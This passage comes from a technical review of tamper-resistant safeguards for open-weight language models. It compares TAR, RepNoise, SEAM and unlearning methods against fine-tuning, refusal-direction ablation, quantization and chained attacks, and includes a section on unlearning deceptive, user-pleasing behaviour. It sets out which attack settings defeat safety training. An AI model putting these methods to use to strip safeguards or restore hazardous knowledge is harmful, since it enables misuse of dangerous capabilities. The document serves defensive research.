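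TAR's resistance depends partly on which attacks the developer trains the model against. An earlier version was not trained against attacks that fine-tune on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards, and two such attacks raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% on average. Adding a short version of the attack to the training reduced this to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore fix weaknesses they know about, but an attacker who holds the weights can choose an attack after those fixes are finished.

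### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in the abstract of the first version of their paper, released in 2024, that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported tests against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps.

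An appendix to the current version explains much of the change. A widely used software library had been overriding the random seeds that the researchers set, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After the researchers corrected this, TAR consistently resisted the attacks for 500 steps. At 1,000 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the data.

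The researchers found a second fault after the first release. One of the datasets meant to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so training partly retaught the knowledge it was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

Another version of TAR protects refusals by rewarding the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. It did much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests according to the results table, or 61.7% according to the text. The same model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

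### Representation noising

Representation noising, or RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove the features that an attacker could use in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works quickly when a model already has features that distinguish one harmful answer from another, because training only has to connect them to the output. RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on harmful examples look like random noise at every layer. RMU, by contrast, pushes activations towards one fixed vector and retrains only a few layers.

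Zloczower and colleagues give the general form of the loss for this family of defences as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}+\alpha R-\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and subtracting it makes those answers less probable. $R$ penalises useful structure in the activations on harmful inputs. RepNoise compares these activations with noise using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. The penalty falls as the activations become harder to distinguish from noise.

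Rosati and colleagues describe their method as removing information about harmful representations, but they tested it by measuring refusals. After they fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, it still refused more than 90% of the test questions. They noted that training with a high learning rate could break the defence.

### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

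Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, so a stronger attack gets through. With their method, SEAM, they try to make the model lose general ability when it is trained on harmful data.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_a$ changes the loss on ordinary examples by about $-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the loss on ordinary examples goes up. SEAM therefore minimises their cosine similarity:

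$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

A short attack might do too little damage to matter. SEAM therefore adds a term that makes harmful answers less probable to begin with, so that the attacker has to take more steps, each of which should do more harm to the model. A third term trains the model on refusals. With weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$$

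To preserve the model's usefulness, SEAM trains it on refusals. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better than training directly on ordinary answers.

The cosine term is awkward to optimise because it already contains gradients, and its own gradient requires second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix of these would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid this by nudging the weights slightly and calculating the gradients again. Let $D_w\,g$ be the change in a gradient $g$ when the weights move by $\epsilon w$, divided by $\epsilon$. Their estimate is then

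$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}\approx\frac{D_u\,g_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}+\frac{D_v\,g_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert},\qquad u=\bar g_a-c\,\bar g_b,\quad v=\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_a$$

Here $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ are the gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ is their cosine similarity. The researchers prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a very small $\epsilon$ causes rounding problems. By default, they train for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples.

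Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models stay mostly harmless under mild attacks and collapse under strong ones, leaving the attacker with nothing useful either way. Their harmful data comes from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, so these results are about refusal. A weight holder whose attack ruins the model can start again with gentler settings, so the defense works only if no setting in between produces a model that is both harmful and useful.

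### Re-testing TAR on hazardous knowledge

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise using the models their developers had published. For TAR, they studied the version with biology knowledge removed. They first repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks with the original code, changing only the random order of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and each attack's best run raised accuracy above 60%.

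This is above the roughly 50% that models can reach from the answer options alone, and not far below the original model's 70.5%. The reported figures fell within the range of the five runs, so there is no reason to think anyone misreported them. An attacker who holds the weights can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a developer who runs it only once may, by luck, underestimate how well it works.

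Qi and colleagues then looked at why TAR worked when it did. They found that the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of an attack, which seems to change the weights so much that the model breaks before it can relearn anything. When they started the attack more gently, the loss fell smoothly and the model consistently recovered most of the accuracy. They suspect that TAR's resistance relies on this early instability, which would make it vulnerable to ordinary techniques for stabilizing training.

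An attack with LoRA also largely broke TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had found this too, but it barely affected their headline average because only two of the 28 attacks in the first release used LoRA. Twenty of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Such an average depends on how many versions of each attack the researchers include.

Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set also recovered most of the biology accuracy. Qi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was probably still in the model, since this data should not contain what TAR removed. They may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than for RMU, where ten harmless texts were enough. This attack ran for 1,000 steps of 64 biology texts each, so it could have taught the model some relevant facts. Tamirisa and colleagues found forget-set material in another of their retain datasets, so such facts can easily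 end up in this kind of data.

Qi and colleagues also found a weakness in the first published TAR model that appeared without any fine-tuning. The model scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, but above 45% when they put the same questions in its normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies. The near-chance score was therefore partly a product of the test format. The higher score does not establish how much biology the model still knew, because a model can get that far by exploiting the answer options. The retrained model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

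### Re-testing the defences that protect refusals

RepNoise did no better under the same testing. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, it largely went back to answering harmful questions. So little harmless data could not have taught the model the subject matter, which suggests that RepNoise had hidden the model's ability to answer these questions without removing it.

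Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning. They first trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each defence, using data about refusals. They then attacked these versions with direction ablation, deleting the direction in the model's activations that carries refusal. They tried three strengths at each of the model's 32 layers and counted a request as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer.

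The table gives the share of BeaverTails requests that produced a harmful answer. For the two middle columns, Kuo and colleagues chose the edits in advance, using a separate set of requests.

| Harmful answers (%) | No attack | One chosen edit | Ten chosen edits | Best of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13 | – | – | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 6 | 15 | 26 |

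The best-of-96 figures overstate what a single edited model can do, especially for TAR, where one chosen edit achieved almost nothing. For SEAM the distinction hardly matters, since a single edit was enough for 58%. Trying 96 edits is realistic for a weight holder who wants a particular answer, because the edits involve no training and it is easy to see whether the model has refused. Picking out the one correct answer to a technical question would be much harder.

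TAR looks considerably more robust than SEAM here, but there are reasons to doubt this. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, and a model that has lost that much general ability may give fewer usable answers of any kind. Kuo and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for TAR on two other benchmarks, giving the full search's success rate as both 62% and 68% on one and as both 33% and 77% on the other. In a separate experiment with the same base model and BeaverTails, ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

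That experiment also included a fine-tuning attack, the kind these defences are designed to resist. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of requests against the original model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR. SEAM's score suggests that the model did not self-destruct as intended, because a model reduced to gibberish would probably not give so many answers that a judge considers harmful. However, Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data than its developers used, so a more faithful version might have done better.

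Beginning the model's reply with a few cooperative words did little on its own, raising the success rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6% for SEAM and from 5% to 9% for TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. The study covers three open-weight models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive defence.

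Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning but trains for longer. They applied six defences to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. The six defences covered both strategies but did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. One simulates a harmful training step and is designed to make the model collapse after it. Another perturbs weights during unlearning, a method from *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* that they adapted from biology knowledge to harmful requests.

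All 72 attacks on defended models, run across three learning rates, left the model more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some increases were tiny, the smallest being 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

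One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout. But this version of Zephyr was less capable from the start, with an average accuracy of 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. VAA failed on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. Accuracy also dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker got a more harmful model that was not very useful.

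Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the limited attacks each defence assumes, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The protection applies near the published weights, and nothing maintains it once training has moved the model away from them. This explanation also fits SEAM, whose two gradients oppose each other at the published weights but may not after the attacker has trained for a few hundred steps.

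### Attempts to strengthen the defences

If protection is strongest near the published weights, one response is to move those weights further from the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on the forgotten examples was about 50% after unlearning, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without those examples stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

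Two properties of the weights predicted which unlearned models would resist relearning. One was the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The other was whether a model with weights partway along that line still performs well; if it does, fine-tuning can easily undo the unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design weight-space regularisation, which steers unlearning towards weights that are harder to connect to the original, and they report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods. The importance of distance fits the evidence from quantization, where rounding the weights often undid unlearning that had barely moved them. But forgetting individual images is a much narrower task than removing a field of science from a language model, and a large distance doesn't guarantee resistance, since random damage also moves the weights a long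 way.

Kuo and colleagues developed ablation-resistant tuning to defend against their own attack. At each training step, the method ablates the model at the layer where ablation helps an attacker most. It then calculates the weight change that would make harmful answers less probable in the ablated model and applies that change to the original weights. TAR uses the same principle with a different attack in its inner loop. A second loss term trains the model on harmless examples to keep it useful. Kuo and colleagues left out training on refusals of harmful requests because they found it made the model refuse more harmless ones.

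On Gemma-3-1B, ablation-resistant tuning reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% and gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time. When it was combined with TAR, ablation succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. These are improvements, but a defence that fails on two requests out of three would not deter many attackers. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open models will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

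Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, applied TAR's idea to deceptive behaviour. They used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that answered correctly when asked neutrally but often confirmed a user's mistaken belief when instructed to please the user. One of their methods trains the model to give the same answer under this pressure as it would without the pressure. They then added a hardening term to the training, which simulates an attacker retraining the model to deceive for 16 steps. In the attacks, they fine-tuned the model on prompts paired with deceptive answers and counted how often it asserted the user's false claim on other questions.

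| False claims asserted (%) | Before attack | After 10 pairs | After 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.1 | 65.2 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B, hardened | 3.3 | 4.0 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.9 | 82.5 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, hardened | 7.8 | 10.7 | 24.3 |

The hardening had simulated attacks of 16 training steps, and each pair used in the test attacks was one step. The defence held against ten pairs in both models, but at twenty-five it failed completely in QwQ and weakened in the DeepSeek model. Training at three times the simulated learning rate also defeated it, bringing the false claims back to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in the DeepSeek model.

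TAR's protection lasted much longer relative to its rehearsal. It was trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps and still held at 500. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that lengthening the rehearsals from 8 steps to 64 made the protection last longer, so developers can gain some resistance by using more computing power. But Tang and Khanna's term made each training step take ten times as much computation, and the hardened models often ignored their instructions. Under pressure, they mentioned the user in only 7% and 4% of their written reasoning, compared with 34% and 14% without hardening and more than 90% in the original models. This was part of the reason they had become less deceptive. The models retained the right answers throughout, so the experiment does not test whether hardening can stop removed knowledge from being recovered.

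### How much resistance independent tests confirm

Step counts are a rough way to compare these results, because a step can cover very different amounts of data. The longest attacks by Zloczower and colleagues took 3,375 steps of eight examples each, or 27,000 examples counting repeats. Most of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR took 1,000 steps of 64 texts each, or 64,000 texts in all. Step counts also leave out settings that decided several outcomes, such as how gently the attack began.

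Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. They cite the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, where TL-15 means a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. A similar rating for open-weight models would be modest on present evidence, since Casper and colleagues reported in their 2026 review that independent tests had confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

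## Comparative benchmarks and combined attacks

Studies of tampering rarely attack the same models for the same length of time and judge success by the same test. If one team fine-tunes a model protected by method A for 50 steps and another fine-tunes a model protected by method B for 1,000, their results don't show which method is stronger. A comparative benchmark applies the same attacks to every defence. The better benchmarks also tune each attack to each model, because re-tests of TAR showed that a gentler start can turn a failed attack into a successful one. They also check that the attacked model still works, since a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

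### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. Five were gradient difference, RMU, representation noising (RepNoise), representation rerouting and TAR. A sixth combined RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the model's activations during training so that the unlearning also holds under perturbation. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate someone who does not know the subject. PB&J finds changes to the activations that do the most harm on the forget set and the least elsewhere. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added the TAR developers' own release, for a total of 65 models.

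Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three of these searched automatically for strings of tokens, one had another language model write and revise the text, and one used a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks optimised vectors at the input or at an inner layer, pruned 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it could not supply the answers to individual questions.

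The table shows the version of each model that best balanced forgetting against general ability, with the most successful attack of each kind.

| | WMDP-Bio, no attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
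| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Tampering raised RMU's accuracy from 26% to 57% and ELM's from 24% to 71%, the same level the original model reached under these attacks. Only TAR resisted the attacks, with an accuracy of 36%, but its conversation score had already collapsed to 0.12 before them. Che and colleagues read TAR's output and found that the model had difficulty with basic fluency.

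The unlearning score in the last column measures how selectively a method forgets. Let $W$ be accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ a weighted average of general ability, half of it from the conversation test. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned model $M'$,

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

A score of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance with no loss of general ability. RMU lost 0.44 on WMDP-Bio and 0.06 in general ability, so it scores 0.38/0.45, or 0.84. These scores are measured before any attack and don't predict how well a method resists one. Representation rerouting and ELM score highest, but tampering restored nearly all the removed knowledge in both.

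Some of the recovered accuracy may come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge. The best prompt attack raised even the original model from 70% to 75%, and a model can reach about 50% from the answer options alone, so RMU's 57% is less conclusive evidence of recovered knowledge than ELM's 71%. However, the benchmark did not include direction ablation, which had fully restored an RMU version of Zephyr in tests by Łucki and colleagues. RMU's apparent advantage over the other methods could be due to this omission.

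Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, although some of the attacks they list ran for 25 to 50 steps. In their most striking result, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts, far too few to teach the model the answers, raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

### How far one attack predicts another

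Che and colleagues measured how much each of eleven attacks raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of these gains that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation, whereas nearly all eleven would have been needed if the attacks had nothing in common. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

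Success rates for the five prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so an evaluator with a limited budget gains little by running all five instead of one or two. Fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently from the prompt attacks. The better of its two forms did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. A developer can therefore use a fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. A prompt test is not a cautious estimate of what tampering might achieve, since prompts got gradient difference to 27% and tampering got it to 67%.

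I would not read too much into the 89%, though.

All 65 models derive from one base model, and most are snapshots of the same eight kinds of training run. The analysis weighted each model by its unlearning score, so TAR, the method that behaved most differently, had little influence on the result. The analysis covers only eleven attacks, and quantization, merging and direction ablation, which it leaves out, might have needed components of their own. Che and colleagues also tried a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Accuracy on that test correlated with WMDP-Bio accuracy at 0.64, but the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio predicted performance on the Institute's test poorly.

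Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, criticise Che and colleagues for relying on multiple-choice accuracy. They compared twelve unlearning methods on the same base model and also had the models write their answers. A separate language model judged whether each written answer contained the correct one. The original model answered 70% of questions correctly, compared with 16% after RMU, 38% after ELM and 2% after NPO. NPO's low score partly reflects damage to the model, which often wrote strings of meaningless characters.

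The ranking of methods also depended on the attack. Among methods with no special hardening, NPO and related methods generally held up better when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on forget-set text. RMU held up better than NPO, as measured by multiple-choice questions, after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. A developer who ran only one of these tests could pick a method that is weaker against the other attack.

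Fan and colleagues also measured how quantization affects unlearned biology knowledge, which the quantization studies had not done. Rounding an RMU model to 4 bits changed its WMDP accuracy from 27% to 26%, and an NPO model stayed at 28%. But when NPO had been used to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the same rounding raised the score for that knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. Quantization may therefore restore less unlearned biology knowledge than the Harry Potter results suggested, although the biology test was multiple-choice only.

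### Tuned attacks and a limit on damage

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned their attacks much more thoroughly. They tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, six fine-tuned it on harmful requests and answers, and one optimised a soft prompt. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate and training length.

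The researchers then discarded every result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the most harmful of the rest. The limit matters because selecting for harmfulness alone tends to favor broken models. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B selected was one whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with harmful requests but probably give little real help.

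Even with the limit, every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended Llama's. But TAR scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and the 10% limit applied to that reduced score.

TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than what it knows. Its harmfulness score reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. The benchmark's results are strong evidence that developers cannot rely on refusals once the weights are public. Hossain and colleagues state that they left out defences that rely on the model's lack of knowledge.

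A model can also get a low harmfulness score because it is weak. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84, though they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing. Size gave no added protection in preliminary tests on two larger models, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning.

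Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three base models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One of them, Booster, trains the model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning makes less progress. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of Booster and TAR they compared had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Defences like these might help a company that screens its customers' training data, but an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to use data that is 98% harmless.

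The soft-prompt attack had relatively little effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was the only attack the researchers did not tune, because one run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. Its results may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do with it.

### Following the whole fine-tuning run

Most studies test a model before an attack and again at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. They define safety at step $t$ as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral combines the two over the whole run. On the 0-to-1 scale of their published scores, it amounts to

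$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The overall score is the product of the safety and general-ability measures, so a defence that ruins the model scores poorly however safe it is. A model that guessed at random on WMDP-Bio and scored 65% on the general tests would get 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49.

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added defence, came first with 0.358. TAR came last with 0.145 in the results table, or 0.161 in the text. TAR's average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Random guessing gives a safety of only 0.75 on four-choice questions, so the TAR model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Hossain and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a TAR model, which left out the required answer letter in 22% of its replies.

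The other rankings are less informative. A Llama model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended one 0.316, but halving the number of texts per step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so each result has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A model also scores better if it knows little biology for any reason, so a small model that never learned much can outscore a larger one that has unlearned it.

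Testing throughout the run showed that models do not degrade steadily and sometimes recover for a while. An attacker who holds the weights can save a copy at every stage and keep the best one, so the defence's worst point in the run matters more than its average. The full curve still helps show how long a defence delays an attack.

### Chaining attacks and keeping the best result

An attacker can also apply one attack to the output of another. Let $s(\theta)$ be how much hazardous knowledge a model with weights $\theta$ shows, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of attacks that includes doing nothing. Then

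$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s\big(a(\theta)\big)\;\le\;\max_{a,b\in\mathcal{A}} s\big(b(a(\theta))\big)$$

The best pair of attacks is at least as effective as the best single attack, because the attacker can skip the second one. A developer who tests attacks one at a time therefore gets a lower bound on what an attacker who holds the weights can do.

Adding another attack to a chain can make it less effective. Kuo and colleagues found that opening the model's reply with cooperative words sometimes made direction ablation less successful. Quantization could have a similar effect. If 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning changed the weights so little, it could also undo a light relearning attack. However, an attacker who tries a bad combination loses only time.

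Chaining attacks helps more when they fail on different models. Suppose three attacks each defeat half of all defences. If their successes are independent, 87.5% of defences will fall to at least one attack, but if they always succeed and fail together, the figure stays at 50%. The 89% result suggests that the attacks overlap, at least in that study, but Fan and colleagues found that defences that resist one kind of fine-tuning can be weaker against another.

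Researchers have tested only a few combined attacks. TamperBench has the most thorough test, with three attacks that train the model to answer harmful requests in a particular framing and then use the same framing in the prompt. One of these was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The other two averaged 0.79 and 0.76, so adding a prompt to fine-tuning did not reliably strengthen the attack. TamperTest includes fine-tuning on harmless text followed by hazardous text, a sequence that had defeated an earlier version of TAR. Researchers have also combined fine-tuning with retrieval by putting reference texts in the prompt.

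None of these four benchmarks tests fine-tuning followed by pruning, quantization, merging or ablation, or a soft prompt optimized for a model that another attack has already weakened. These omissions are serious because the attacks need only tools that a weight holder already has. Casper and colleagues conclude that no testing framework yet comes close to covering the full range of tampering.

The number of possible combinations partly explains this. Eleven attacks make 110 ordered pairs and 990 ordered triples. Testing every pair on one model at 40 settings each would take 4,400 runs and still not cover every combination of the two attacks' settings. Evaluators will have to choose which combinations to test, and could sensibly start with attacks that work in different ways, such as fine-tuning followed by ablation, instead of several similar prompt searches.

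### Steps, tokens, processor-hours and money

Comparing resistance also requires a common measure of how much work an attack takes. The table lists the longest fine-tuning runs in the four benchmarks, in steps and in texts.

| | Steps | Texts per step | Texts processed, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Fan and colleagues, forget-set text | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Fan and colleagues, unrelated tasks | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |
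| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 1,024 | 16 | 16,384 |

The run with 250 steps processed twice as many texts as the run with 500. Counting texts is better than counting steps, but texts vary in length, so tokens are a closer measure of computation. Neither texts processed nor tokens processed measures how much material the attacker had to collect, because training can repeat texts. Hossain and colleagues used only 1,350 distinct texts, and their longest runs went through them about twelve times. Where hazardous text is hard to find, the number of distinct examples may matter more.

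Che and colleagues instead counted passes through the model. Their fine-tuning attacks needed 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes, while one search for token strings needed up to 25,600 forward passes. They warn that passes do not correspond exactly to computation, because the inputs differed in length. Still, a gap this large suggests that someone with the weights can do more damage with less computation than someone who can only search for prompts.

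O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that no earlier study they reviewed had used more steps or more distinct examples on models of at least a billion parameters. Processor-hours are the easiest unit to convert into money. Their heaviest attack took 34 processor-hours, which would cost 68 dollars at an assumed rental price of two dollars per hour.

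Each step of that attack processed about 30,000 tokens and took about six seconds. At the same speed, a smaller attack with eight texts of 512 tokens per step would process about 4,100 tokens per step, in less than a second. Three thousand such steps would take about 40 minutes and cost around three dollars. An attack of thousands of steps can therefore fit the estimate by Casper and colleagues of minutes and tens of dollars. Larger models would cost more, roughly in proportion to their size.

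An attack's size relative to pretraining depends on whether it is measured in tokens or computation. The largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1/1,800 of the tokens used to pretrain the model, but about 1/450 of the processor time.

These figures cover one successful run and leave out the search for settings that work. Trying 40 settings for each of TamperBench's eight fine-tuning attacks takes 320 runs per model. An evaluator has to pay for all of them, but an attacker can start from settings researchers have published. None of the four benchmarks measures the skill or working time an attack requires, which could matter more to an inexperienced attacker than the price of the processors.

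## What can be proved about resistance to fine-tuning

Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. A proof could show that every attack in a whole family would need at least a given number of training steps, or amount of computation, to restore the knowledge.

A guarantee of resistance to fine-tuning can cover only a limited set of attacks. Someone who holds the weights can overwrite the whole file with the weights of another model that has the knowledge, and nothing about the published model can slow that down. The guarantee therefore has to state which weights the attacker trains, with what optimiser, step sizes and data, and what the attacker may do to the file before training.

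Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, set this out formally. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the attacker's data, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of an attack $\mathcal{A}$, and $\ell$ the loss at which the attack counts as successful. The recovery time is the first step at which the average loss, over the attack's randomness, gets that low:

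$$\tau(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le \ell\}$$

A certificate takes some property of the released model, $\gamma(\theta)$, and turns it into a number of steps $B$ that even the fastest attack in the family $\mathfrak{A}$ needs:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about the hazardous material does not necessarily need many steps to learn it. This is a problem for the obvious candidate for $\gamma$, the mutual information that Deeb and Roger used to define removal.

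### No information, and recovery in one step

Their smallest counterexample is a model with a single weight $a$. The input $X$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the correct label $Y$ equals $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a=0$, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the label. The weight carries none either, because the developer could have released the same 0 if the correct label had been the opposite of $X$.

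An attacker now fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. Since $X^2=1$, the squared loss on every example is

$$\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The gradient is $a-1$, which is $-1$ at the released weight. One step of size 1 moves the weight to $0-(-1)=1$, where the loss is zero and every answer is right. A guarantee based only on zero information would also have to cover this model, so it cannot show that recovery takes more than one step.

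The attacker's examples supplied the rule. The model only needed an input that already separated the two cases, so that changing a single weight was enough. A language model that never learned a hazardous subject may be in a similar position if it has learned useful features from related, harmless subjects.

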